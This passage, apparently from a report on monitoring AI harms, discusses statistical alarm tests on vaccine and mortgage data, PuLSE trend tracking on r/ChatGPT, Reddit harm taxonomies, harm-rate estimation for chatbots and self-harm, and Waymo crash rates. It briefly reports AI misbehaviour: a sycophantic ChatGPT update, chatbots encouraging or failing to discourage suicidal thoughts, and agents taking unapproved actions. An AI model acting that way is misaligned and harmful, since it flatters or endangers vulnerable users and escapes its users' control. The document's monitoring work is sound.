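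The test could have searched for every side effect at once, and this would have required fewer extra reports than one might expect. With 1,000 side effects and 29 groups, there would be 29,000 tests, and the threshold would rise from ln 290 to ln 290,000. In the earlier example, the alarm would take about 69 reports of the side effect in question instead of 31. The bigger problem would be the number of correct but useless alarms. For example, reports of problems in pregnancy come overwhelmingly from younger women, whatever the vaccine does.

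Myocarditis reports have a milder form of the same problem. Unvaccinated people also get myocarditis, and if it is more common in young men anyway, they would be over-represented in reports about a harmless vaccine. Vaccine monitoring usually compares reports with the number of cases doctors would expect without vaccination. Dai and colleagues' test compares young men's share of reports only with their share of vaccinated people. It can show that young men have more myocarditis after vaccination, but other evidence, such as follow-up studies with full health records, is needed to show that the vaccine is the cause.

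The stated justification for β = 2 is also weak. It assumes that young men without myocarditis would submit mistaken reports at no more than twice the average reporting rate, so an alarm at β = 2 proves only that *some* of the young men's reports are genuine. The formula for relative risk gives a more useful answer. The test still flagged young men at β = 3, so they had more myocarditis than average unless they submitted at least three times as many reports per case as average.

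It seems unlikely that young men were such eager reporters in March 2021, since men don't dominate VAERS in general. *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Doses Among Adults*, which covers September 2021 to February 2022, found that women were the subject of 66.1% of VAERS reports about booster doses, while men accounted for 26 of the 37 confirmed myocarditis cases. The assumption is less safe for the alarms in May because publicity can stimulate reporting, as *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* notes. A doctor who has just read about myocarditis in teenage boys is more likely to report the next case.

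The dates in the table may also be too early. A news article from 25 May, *CDC Now Watching for Cases of Heart Inflammation Following COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021), says that VAERS had received roughly 125 reports since January, but the replay had already counted 256 by 10 May. The two counts may use different definitions. If CDC staff had only half as many reports, the alarm would have come later.

The order in which the reports arrived seems to have helped as well. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, and the strict Z-test did so in about 20. In the real order, they needed 61 and 69 reports, respectively. One possible reason is that most teenagers could not yet get a vaccine in March, so young men made up a larger share of the early reports than of the whole collection. The tests' guarantees, at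 least in their basic form, assume that the mix of reports stays the same over time. Dai and colleagues say they can relax this assumption, but a later abstract by Dai and colleagues still lists drawing reliable conclusions from such uneven data as an open problem.

Later studies did confirm the medical finding that young men had the highest risk of myocarditis. According to an opinion article published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, only the original version of the vaccines showed a statistically significant excess of the condition.

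### Simulated complaints about mortgages

Nobody knows the true value of b for the vaccine reports, so they can't be used to check how well the test works when complaints are misleading. Dai and colleagues therefore also tried the test on US mortgage applications, for which they could calculate b. The US government publishes details of these applications, and in 2021 the news organisation The Markup found large racial disparities in approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

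The harm they wanted to detect was the rejection of someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning low debts for their income. No real complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them. Only rejected applicants could complain, but these included people with heavy debts, whose complaints were false alarms for this purpose. The researchers tried three assumptions about who would complain:

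| Who complains | Chance of complaining, from the healthiest finances to the weakest | Highest true b | Alarm at β = 1.2 | Alarm at β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 90%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 1.4 | 638 reports (relative risk 1.70) | 16,425 (1.98) |
| Everyone who is rejected | 100% for all | 2.3 | 519 (1.65) | 9,977 (1.89) |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 10%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 2.7 | 403 (1.65) | 4,629 (1.76) |

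The last two columns show the average number of reports the betting test needed to raise an alarm, over 100 random orderings, and the true relative risk of the first group it flagged. At β = 1.8, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in one ordering.

The aim was to find groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2, and on average the test did so comfortably, which is better than it guarantees. Guaranteeing a relative risk of 1.2 when b may be as high as 2.7 would have required a β of 3.24. The researchers stopped at 1.8, which allows for a b of only 1.5. The test did well because the groups with the most harm in this data happened to stand out under all three assumptions, and it might do worse on another dataset.

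The test raised alarms fastest when the complaints were most misleading, and the groups it flagged in those cases tended to have a lower relative risk, so a quick alarm was not a sign of severe harm. With β raised from 1.2 to 1.8, the test found worse-affected groups but required 11 to 26 times as many reports.

The other two tests had more obvious weaknesses. At β = 1.2, the approximate Z-test needed only 60 to 85 reports, close to the researchers' minimum of 50, and it flagged groups with a lower relative risk. In one combination of settings, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, which is almost no extra harm. The strict Z-test, by contrast, raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 orderings when β = 1.8 and complaints came mostly from people with healthy finances.

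In the simulation, the chance of complaining depended only on an applicant's finances, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same debts were equally likely to complain. Real monitoring is harder because groups also differ in how readily they report, and the simulation provides little evidence of how the test would handle that.

The definition of harm is also questionable. A group's harm rate was the share of *all* its members who were financially healthy and were rejected, so it depends partly on how many members are financially healthy. Suppose lenders reject 10% of financially healthy applicants in every group. If 60% of one group and 30% of another are financially healthy, their harm rates are 6% and 3%, and the first group appears to be harmed twice as much although lenders treat both alike. A better test for discrimination would compare each group's share of relevant complaints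 with its share of *financially healthy* applicants.

### Choosing β and counting the groups

An administrator has to choose β without knowing b. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and, if the test quickly raises an alarm, running it again on the same reports with higher values. This doesn't add to the risk of false alarms, because the highest β that raises an alarm is a lower limit on the group's over-representation, and the chance that this limit is ever too high stays within the error level. The pharmacy might start at 1.2 and report the resulting limit.

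To determine b, the pharmacy needs evidence from outside the reports, such as random checks of each group's conversations. Collecting more reports will not help. Until the pharmacy has that evidence, anyone who claims that the assistant harms older customers more should also give the value of b that would overturn the claim.

The test also assumes that the administrator knows each group's share of the population. The pharmacy probably knows its customers' ages, but a charity that collects reports about ChatGPT has no list of ChatGPT users and would have to rely on surveys. If a group is 25% larger than the administrator thinks, an alarm at β = 2 shows over-representation by a factor of only 1.6.

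The vaccine data that Dai and colleagues used gave separate figures for age and sex but not for the two combined. They estimated the share of men aged 18 to 29 by multiplying the share of people aged 18 to 29 by the share of men. This is correct only if the proportion of men is the same at every age. If young women got vaccinated faster than young men, the method overstates the young men's share and the test raises an alarm too late. If young men got vaccinated faster, the method understates their share and the test raises an alarm too easily.

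VAERS reports do not include race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not test whether myocarditis affected some ethnic groups more than others. The pharmacy will have to decide which personal details to ask for before it knows which ones matter, and its form should explain why it asks for them.

The test takes longer to flag smaller groups. Suppose one group makes up 10% of users and another 1%, and each group's share of reports is five times its share of users, or 50% and 5%. With β = 2 and a stake of 1, the test flags the larger group after about 31 reports in total and the smaller one after about 380. It needs a similar number of reports from each group, about 16 and 19, but those from the smaller group take far longer to arrive.

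Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, checked whether 156 groups of patients were large enough to compare two predictive models reliably. Three-quarters of the groups defined by one characteristic were large enough, compared with 31.3% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. The study did not use reports, but a reporting scheme would face the same shortage of people.

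If the pharmacy is worried about a group that makes up 1% of its customers, it shouldn't wait for 380 reports. That group has about 1,000 conversations a month, and staff could read several hundred of them.

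## Detecting new and growing problems in free text

Someone had to choose myocarditis as the condition to look for before the vaccine test could begin. The pharmacy would have the same difficulty if customers began using its assistant in a way nobody expected, for example as a counsellor when they felt lonely. It has no category for this use, so no count would rise. The evidence would be in free text, such as comments on the reporting form, emails to customer service and social media posts. An analyst has to find the subjects that recur in the text, then work out whether mentions of any of them are growing or only rose for a week.

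In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), a method for detecting both new and growing problems. They tried it on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

### How PuLSE finds subjects and watches them

PuLSE converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning, as Clio does with conversations. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild those numbers from a few "features". In the main analysis, it had 128 features and could use only four per post, which encourages features that match recurring subjects, such as login problems. A language model then reads example posts for each feature and describes what they have in common.

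Researchers don't have to list the subjects in advance, and one post can have several features. Clio would have to put a post about both using ChatGPT for therapy and worrying about privacy into a single group. Otherwise, the choice of algorithm made little difference. When the researchers tried k-means, which Clio uses, only six of the 128 features had no counterpart in its results.

The next step is to track each feature's share of the day's posts. An analyst picks the features worth watching, and PuLSE runs the betting test from the vaccine example on each of them. The null hypothesis is that a feature's share is no more than β times its average before the watch began. Dai and colleagues set β at 1.05, so they were looking for a rise of more than 5%, with an overall error level of 10%. Every day, the imaginary gambler's money changes like this:

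new money = old money × (1 + stake × (today's share − β × past share))

If the analyst monitors one feature, the alarm sounds when the initial $1 has grown to $10; if the analyst monitors three, the $1 for any one of them must grow to $30. Unlike in the test for group differences, the analyst can read posts before choosing which features to monitor, because each test counts only the posts that arrive after that choice.

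PuLSE also checks whether its features still describe what people write. If the network rebuilds new posts clearly worse than the ones it learned from (again by more than 5%), PuLSE learns a new set of features from all the posts so far. On r/ChatGPT this happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The April 2025 update dropped a feature for Google's Bard and added one for its successor, Gemini. After each update, an analyst has to match the old features, some of which have split or merged, with the new ones and restart the tests.

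This check is weak at catching a problem that is both new and rare, because it averages the error over all posts. Suppose 1% of posts concern something new and the network rebuilds them with twice the error of the rest. The average error rises by only 1%, so PuLSE keeps its old features. Staff could partly make up for this by regularly reading the posts that the features describe worst.

### Why a slow alarm ignores bursts

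Suppose complaints that the pharmacy's assistant confuses two inhalers made up 5% of comments last year, and the share then rises to 10% and stays there. At a stake of 1, the highest that the published version of the test allows, the gambler's money grows by 4.75% a day and reaches $10 after about 50 days. If the pharmacy watches 64 features, the target is $640, which the gambler reaches after about 140 days.

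Changes in rare subjects take far longer to detect. A complaint that rises from 0.1% of comments to 0.5% has become five times as common, but the money grows by only 0.4% a day, so the alarm would take more than a year and a half to go off.

The same slowness protects against overreacting to short bursts of complaints. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 11.3% of posts on r/ChatGPT complained about the removal of the older model GPT-4o. Seven days at that level would turn $1 into about $2.10, so the burst alone would not set off an alarm.

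The pharmacy could also bet on each comment separately instead of on each day's share. With 100 comments a day and a stake of 1, it would detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.5% after about 950 comments, or ten days. But many complaints on a single day could also trigger the alarm. It would make sense to run both, using the fast version to decide what staff should read and the slow one to judge whether a change has lasted.

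### Therapy and attachment on r/ChatGPT

The study covers 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Most of the trends show ChatGPT becoming ordinary. Posts about programming, for example, fell from 5.0% of the total in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025. People were surely still using ChatGPT to write code, but they probably no longer thought it worth posting about. A falling share of posts is therefore poor evidence that a use, or a problem, has declined.

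Posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%, and posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

That date is approximate, because the researchers allowed a trend to change slope only at one of twelve major releases, and the nearest alternatives were in January and July 2024. The analysis could therefore have dated a rise that began in April, when OpenAI introduced a memory feature, to the GPT-4o release. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the change.

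More posts about a subject doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Among posts about therapy but not attachment, 20% included a personal story about ChatGPT's good effects, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Therapy and attachment were separate subjects, with only 364 posts about both. People who wrote about therapy mentioned privacy more than twice as often as average, while those who wrote about attachment more often complained that the model had recently got worse. A company would need to respond differently to each.

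To see when PuLSE would have noticed, the researchers replayed the posts in order. The date depends heavily on which features they used and how many they assumed someone was watching:

| Features learned in | Feature watched | Alarm if watching 1 feature | Watching 3 | Watching 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Using ChatGPT as a therapist | Never | Never | Never |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | 19 December 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
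| April 2024 | Emotional reliance on AI as a therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 17 December 2024 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise the alarm on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. The first set of features failed completely, even when only one feature was monitored. That set included a feature about therapy, but the network had learned it from the forum's first 16 weeks, and it probably fitted later posts too poorly to register the growth. The early alarm therefore depended on PuLSE relearning its features a month before GPT-4o came out.

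It also depended on hindsight, because the researchers picked the features closest to therapy after they knew that therapy mattered. Another feature, gratitude towards ChatGPT, would have set off an alarm at about the same time, but probably no one in 2024 would have thought to watch it. An administrator could avoid choosing by watching all 64 features, which would have delayed the alarm only until 17 December. But other subjects grew too, including hallucinations and saved memories, so staff would probably have had many alarms to sort through.

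There were hints before the alarm would have sounded. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a document about GPT-4o in August 2024, and newspapers were running stories about AI therapy that autumn. Those stories were mostly anecdotes, whereas PuLSE would have given outsiders the first published evidence that the subject was growing.

### Telling growth from attention

PuLSE tracks each subject's share of posts because the total number of posts varies so much. r/ChatGPT averaged 125 posts a day over the three years but about 700 a day in the week after GPT-5's release, when raw counts for almost any subject would have jumped. Shares can mislead too, since a surge of posts about one subject lowers the share of every other, even if people write about those just as often, so an analyst should look at both counts and shares.

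The number of different people writing also matters. One doctor wrote about a third of the comments on the hospital's AI scribe, but no one person dominated the r/ChatGPT posts. Those posts came from 89,346 people, only 32 of whom posted more than 50 times, and the 2,926 posts about attachment came from 2,665 people.

Another check is to compare equal periods before and after a release. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) did this with 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products. It found a backlash after GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1, which suggests that part of the anger was temporary.

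Their data also shows why the earlier trend has to be subtracted. Among posts that mentioned OpenAI's products, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, about 0.12 percentage points a week. At that rate, two neighbouring eight-week periods would differ by about 0.9 points even if nothing had happened between them. OpenAI's releases changed the negative share by only half a point on average. Complaints were common everywhere, with 38% of posts negative and 20% positive, so a forum with more negative posts than positive ones does not necessarily indicate a problem.

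Organised campaigns can keep people posting about a subject for longer than a burst of attention. After GPT-5's release, users who wanted the old model back formed a movement called Keep4o. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 6,262 of the movement's posts, or 10.9% of those that fitted a theme, were about its own collective action. Such posts come from real people with a grievance, but their number partly reflects how well the movement was organised.

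### A third of complaints and a fiftieth of use

In the week after GPT-5's release, 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 of them, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's researchers had estimated that companionship and social or emotional matters made up only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, roughly a sixteenth of the share among the complaints.

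Dai and colleagues reasonably call this "some evidence of the magnitude of impact", or of how users perceived it. But the factor of 16 does not measure severity, because one percentage counts posts and the other counts messages. If 10% of users had occasional emotional conversations, those conversations could still be 2% of messages, and the same users would be over-represented among the complaints by a factor of three rather than 16.

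People who lose something they are attached to may also be especially likely to post about it, just as the pharmacy's older customers may complain more readily. And because the complaints were about losing GPT-4o, we can't tell from them whether talking to it had helped or harmed people.

Usage share is a bad guide to how much a change will upset people. OpenAI briefly restored GPT-4o after the backlash. In January 2026 it announced the model's final retirement, noting in *Retiring GPT‑4o and older models* that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that percentage refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it is about 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

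The protesters had practical as well as emotional reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the Keep4o campaign, found emotional attachment in about 27% of posts and practical dependence, such as work routines built around GPT-4o, in about 13%. The attachment figure is close to the 30.5% on r/ChatGPT, but campaigners are more committed than people who complain in general.

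### Building a list of harms from Reddit

PuLSE follows one forum about one product. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), written by a team mostly from Google, searched 1,000 Reddit forums for harms from any AI system. A language model built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts, without starting from an existing list.

The model picked out about 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million written between January 2025 and June 2026. It summarised each one and extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks". It then merged similar concepts in batches, arranged the 20,000 most common into categories, and assigned every post to at least one category. The computing cost about $3,515.

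The result fully covers 13 of the 24 kinds of risk in an expert taxonomy from MIT and partly covers another eight. It misses concentration of power, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, which people rarely describe as personal experiences. But it includes harms that the taxonomy lacks, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. It also includes harm to people who may never have used the system, such as victims of deepfake pornography.

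Two researchers checked samples of the model's work by hand:

| Step | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out posts about AI harms | 100 posts | 70% of the selected posts belonged; reported recall of 97% |
| Summarising the harm | 100 posts | 93% factually right, 96% included the main harm |
| Assigning categories | 60 posts with 129 labels | 89.2% of labels right; the two researchers agreed 71.7% of the time before discussion |

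If 70% is typical, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't describe an AI harm. The recall of 97% is also too optimistic for the whole collection. The researchers checked 50 posts the model had selected and 50 it had rejected, and the figures imply that one of the rejections was a mistake. If the model was wrong about one in 50 of the roughly 5.2 million posts it rejected, it missed roughly 100,000 posts about harms, and its recall was about 80%. This estimate rests on a single post, so it could be far too high or too low.

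Rare problems can disappear at the merging stage, because more than half of the merged concepts were too uncommon to reach the final step. The largest category, general frustration, applies to 45% of posts and includes many routine complaints.

Rowe and colleagues also tracked each category's count and share of posts over time. Posts about AI agents taking unapproved actions rose steeply in early 2026. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI made up a steadily growing share of posts. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over AI companions, with sharp peaks in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI replaced and then retired GPT-4o.

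The overall growth in posts about harms is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of such posts in May and June 2026, then looked back to January 2025. This selection alone could make the total rise, because it would include forums where people had just started discussing AI harms and leave out those where people had discussed them in 2025 and then stopped.

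Rowe and colleagues write that their method shortens detection "from months to days". The peaks were visible within days, but the model had built its categories from all 18 months of posts, including those written after each event. It is not yet known whether the model would have created a category for companion grief in August 2025 from only the posts available then.

### Who posts and what they leave out

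Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the public, and they choose what to write about, so a problem that mainly affects older people may never come up there. This can also skew comparisons between products. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions of seven chatbots, found that people associated Gemini more with privacy risks and Claude more with security risks. The difference may come from the products themselves, or only from the people who use and discuss them.

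Which complaints spread also depends on the site. In their proposal for AIR, Dai and colleagues suggest that when Twitter users complained about sycophancy in April 2025, likes and reposts worked as a crude form of aggregation by showing OpenAI how many people agreed. The Reddit threads about "spiritual delusions" described a more serious problem and reached national magazines, but they read as individual stories and did not lead to a comparable public response.

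AI systems also write some of the posts. On r/ChatGPT, long passages of poetic prose that appear to be AI-generated rose from 1.0% of posts in January 2023 to 6.8% in April 2025. These passages were a useful sign of how people were using ChatGPT, but elsewhere generated posts could be mistaken for a wave of real complaints.

Most importantly, posts don't show how many people used the system. ChatGPT's users multiplied over the three years, growing faster than the number of posts on r/ChatGPT, so posts per user fell regardless of how harms per user changed. If posts about the pharmacy's assistant trigger an alarm, staff should read a sample to find out what people are describing, then look for the same thing in the assistant's own conversations.

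## Estimating harm rates from reports and exposure together

Suppose a chatbot's developer receives 100 reports of a harm in one year and 300 in the next, while the number of users grows from 10 million to 40 million. The count has tripled, but reports per million users have fallen from 10 to 7.5, so the chatbot seems to have become safer. It may not have. If people reported 10% of harms in the first year and only 5% in the second, the chatbot became half as harmful again per user:

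| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Users | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Reports per million users | 10 | 7.5 | × 0.75 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 5% | × 0.5 |
| Harms per million users | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 6,000 | × 6 |

Since the number of reports is exposure × harm rate × reporting rate, the changes in these three multiply too: here 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3. To find the change in the harm rate, the developer rearranges the formula:

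change in harm rate = change in reports ÷ (change in exposure × change in reporting rate)

Estimating the change in the harm rate takes less information than calculating the rate itself. The developer needs to know only how much the share of harms that people report has changed, not the share itself. If that share stayed the same, the harm rate fell by a quarter, whether people reported 10% of harms or 1%. The harm rate rose only if the share fell by more than a quarter.

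The pharmacy could measure such a change by repeating its random checks of conversations each year. If 20 of 200 customers with a wrong dose sent a report one year and 10 of 200 did the next, the reporting rate has probably halved, though with numbers this small, some of the drop could be chance.

### Defining what to count

Published totals of AI incidents usually come without exposure data. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and take the rise as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. That may be true, but the totals can't show it. ChatGPT alone grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, so incidents per user could have fallen a good deal.

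*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from epidemiology to separate harm from exposure. An analyst first writes a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The pharmacy might ask how many of the customers who ask the assistant about a dose get a wrong answer each year.

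Whether the harm rate rises or falls can depend on the unit of exposure. If each user in the chatbot example also had twice as many conversations in the second year, harms per user rose by half while harms per conversation fell by a quarter.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Read the number directly from an authoritative source, such as a crash register.
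2. Combine partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user figures.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

We can be no more confident in a harm rate than in the weaker of the two estimates behind it. Mengesha and colleagues sometimes decline to estimate a rate, and they treat this as a finding because it shows where data is missing. For example, they give no rate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Campaigners have documented about two cases a year in the United States, and seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them.

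If the evidence is good enough, the two trends place the question in one of four categories, which the framework calls trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue as before |

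The chatbot at the start of this section would be Mitigating if the reporting rate had stayed the same, but because reporting dropped, it is Escalating. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when two periods are compared. This is correct, but the analyst still needs some evidence that the bias was stable.

### Chatbots and self-harm

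The framework's main example asks about conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many of these, per calendar year, does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them? Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025. They found no direct count, so they combined partial sources:

1. **Users.** From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users who are American, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
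2. **Exposure.** They applied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, to every chatbot and both years. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they assumed that 60% of these conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

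The number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds, an increase of 1.6 million, but exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The classification is therefore Mitigating, with medium confidence.

Mengesha and colleagues also simulated errors of up to a factor of about two in the harm estimates and up to about 1.5 in the exposure estimates. The resulting weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable. The Unclassifiable weight is high because the method is designed to be cautious. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulated cases and rises in about 14%, and only the difference, about 68%, counts as classifiable.

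The 60% and 33% are averages of the assumed failure rates, weighted by use, so the user numbers affect them only slightly and the 0.15% cancels out. The classification depends mostly on whether OpenAI's test results reflect ordinary conversations, including those with other companies' chatbots, and the simulation doesn't test this. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so 4 million is probably much too high.

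The direction is easier to believe, at least for ChatGPT, because OpenAI separately estimated a large improvement in real conversations. The direction may be wrong for Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers and suggest analysing them separately.

Comparing whole years also hides the decline in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, bad conversations reached more than 600,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December. An official who saw only the yearly totals would conclude that the problem was still growing.

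### How 12 database entries became 110,025 harms

Mengesha and colleagues also had a language model search the AI Incident Database to establish a minimum number of harms. For 2024, it found two matching entries, both about individual suicides, and counted two harms. For 2025, it found 12 entries and counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

The 12 entries were very different from each other:

- Six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.
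- Three described safety tests in which chatbots had given bad answers.
- Three were composite entries, which cover a general pattern instead of one event. They concerned a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a review of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

OpenAI's statement and the review of chatbot characters account for almost the entire count. If the language model assigned round numbers to those two entries, the other ten account for only 14 to 25 harms. The increase in harm from 2024 to 2025 depends on what one counts. Individual cases tripled, entries rose sixfold, and assessed harms rose at least 5,000-fold.

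Even 10,014 is not a safe minimum, because OpenAI's statement counted people in distress, not bad answers from ChatGPT, and the safety tests did not involve real users seeking help. The framework's rule is not to infer a trend from the database if either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless mention that the database counts point in the same direction as their main estimate. These problems had little effect on the classification, because a minimum of 10,014 barely affects an estimate of 4 million.

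The OECD's collection of news about AI incidents had a similar problem. It contained eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite entries, one event remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The counts fell partly because the OECD's software groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same death can become a new entry.

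A total such as "362 incidents" can't be read as a number of harms. A database would be more useful for estimating harm rates if it published the number of distinct events and the number of people harmed in each, and excluded composite entries from both totals.

### Driverless cars and miles driven

The data on driverless cars are much better. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the crash reports and mileage to compare Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024.

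The researchers began with 1,692 records from all companies. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation, which left 736. They read the accounts of these crashes and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 159 of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

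Waymo's crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The result depended on judging which crashes were serious enough to count. Without that filter, Waymo's count would have been 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, and it would have looked almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. Some filter like this is clearly necessary, because companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while about half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

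The judgements were subjective, but many of them would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate if it had 203 crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they considered too minor.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. These are the main rates per million miles:

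| Measure | Source and period | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes worth reporting to police | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with any injury | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Crashes with any injury | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crashes in which an airbag deployed | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
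| Crashes with serious injury or death | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two sources give very similar estimates of how much lower Waymo's injury rate is than human drivers', but the rates themselves differ by a factor of about 2.5 for both groups. Waymo raises the human rate to account for unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts any alleged injury to anyone in its own crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues left out crashes they judged too minor to report.

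The agreement is weaker within cities. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's crash rate there is 90% lower than the human rate by its own comparison and 76% lower by the IIHS comparison. In Phoenix, Waymo's comparison shows the smaller reduction, 71% against 81%. Some of these discrepancies may arise because the two comparisons cover different periods.

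### Which human drivers to compare with

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title that the human benchmark is too low. The average rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

Teoh and colleagues agree that having a lower rate than humans doesn't make a car "safe", and consider both comparisons legitimate. Waymo defends using all drivers because that shows how its cars change the current level of safety. It says a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but difficult, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Police records show how many crashes involved alcohol, but a rate for sober drivers can't be calculated without their mileage.

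The average driver seems the right benchmark for judging whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's roads, provided the robotaxis replace trips that average drivers would have made. This comparison is poorly suited to judging whether a particular crash was acceptable.

Several other details affect whether the rates are comparable:

- **Empty cars.** Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Fewer people can be hurt in such crashes, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better.
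- **Crashes or vehicles.** When two cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi company's crashed vehicles with the national number of crashes would make the company look much worse than it is.
- **Rare harms.** The Waymo cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but at the human rate one would expect only about 1.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

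Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. That is a sensible way to judge the overall crash rate, but one event can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the average. In 2023 a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. It had not published enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate its crash rate, so a good rate could not have reassured them.

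### When the reporting rules change

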